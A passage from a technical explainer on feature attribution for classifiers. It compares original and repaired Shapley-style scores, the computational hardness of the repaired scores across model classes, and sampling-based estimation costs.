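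| Classifier and instance | Feature | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Guidelines | 23/64 | 1/3 |
| | Theory | −9/64 | 0 |
| | Framework | 15/64 | 1/3 |
| | Applications | 15/64 | 1/3 |
| $x_1$ chooses between $x_2$ and $x_3$, instance 1, 1, 1 | $x_1$ | 0 | 1/6 |
| | $x_2$ | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| | $x_3$ | 1/8 | 1/6 |

Repaired scores are never negative, because adding a feature can't break a guarantee. They are 0 exactly for irrelevant features, since a feature is relevant exactly when it can complete a guarantee. Among relevant features, the scores still show differences in importance. In the linear classifier with 1,000 features, the first feature has a score of 0.75 and each of the others has a score of about 0.00025.

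Létoffé and colleagues also require the scores to stay the same when the classes are renamed and to work for classes that aren't numbers. The repaired scores meet both requirements. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists both, along with the one about relevance.

The repair also discards information. In the conference example, "guidelines" no longer ranks above "framework", even though it raises the chance of acceptance more. The repaired scores don't show whether a feature's value counts for or against the prediction.

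### The cost of the repair

Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired scores is NP-hard even for deterministic and decomposable circuits, whose original scores can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent. A feature is irrelevant exactly when its repaired score is 0, so computing the score also decides relevance, which is NP-complete for these circuits. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out in 2023 that the same difficulty applies to any repair that gives a score of 0 to the irrelevant features and only to them.

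The argument extends to other models for which deciding relevance is hard:

| Model | Original scores, uniform distribution | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
| Truth tables | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuits | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Linear threshold classifiers | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| ORs of ANDs, voting forests | #P-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |

The result for truth tables has limited use because a table for $n$ binary features has $2^n$ rows. For linear classifiers, the repaired scores are the Shapley values of a weighted majority game, which are #P-hard to compute. The argument doesn't cover decision trees, where relevance can be decided in polynomial time. The repaired scores for trees could still be hard to compute, because they depend on how many coalitions of each size block every path to another class.

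For neural networks and voting forests, finding the value of even one coalition now means answering a coNP question. Sampling random orders of the features can reduce the number of these checks. In each order, exactly one feature completes the guarantee, and with 32 features, a binary search finds it in five checks. Estimating one repaired score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 orders, the same number of samples as for any other probability. Ignatiev and colleagues' solver took about 0.027 seconds per check on their dataset with 32 features. At that speed, the estimate would take about 41 minutes, compared with 0.85 seconds for one prime implicant explanation.

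Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé propose an estimator called nuSHAP for the repaired scores. They describe it as efficient in practice and their experiments as preliminary. In any estimate based on sampled orders, a score of 0 no longer proves that a feature is irrelevant. In the linear classifier with 1,000 features, all 999 minor features are relevant, but each has about a 78% chance of never completing the guarantee in 1,000 sampled orders and so getting an estimated score of 0.
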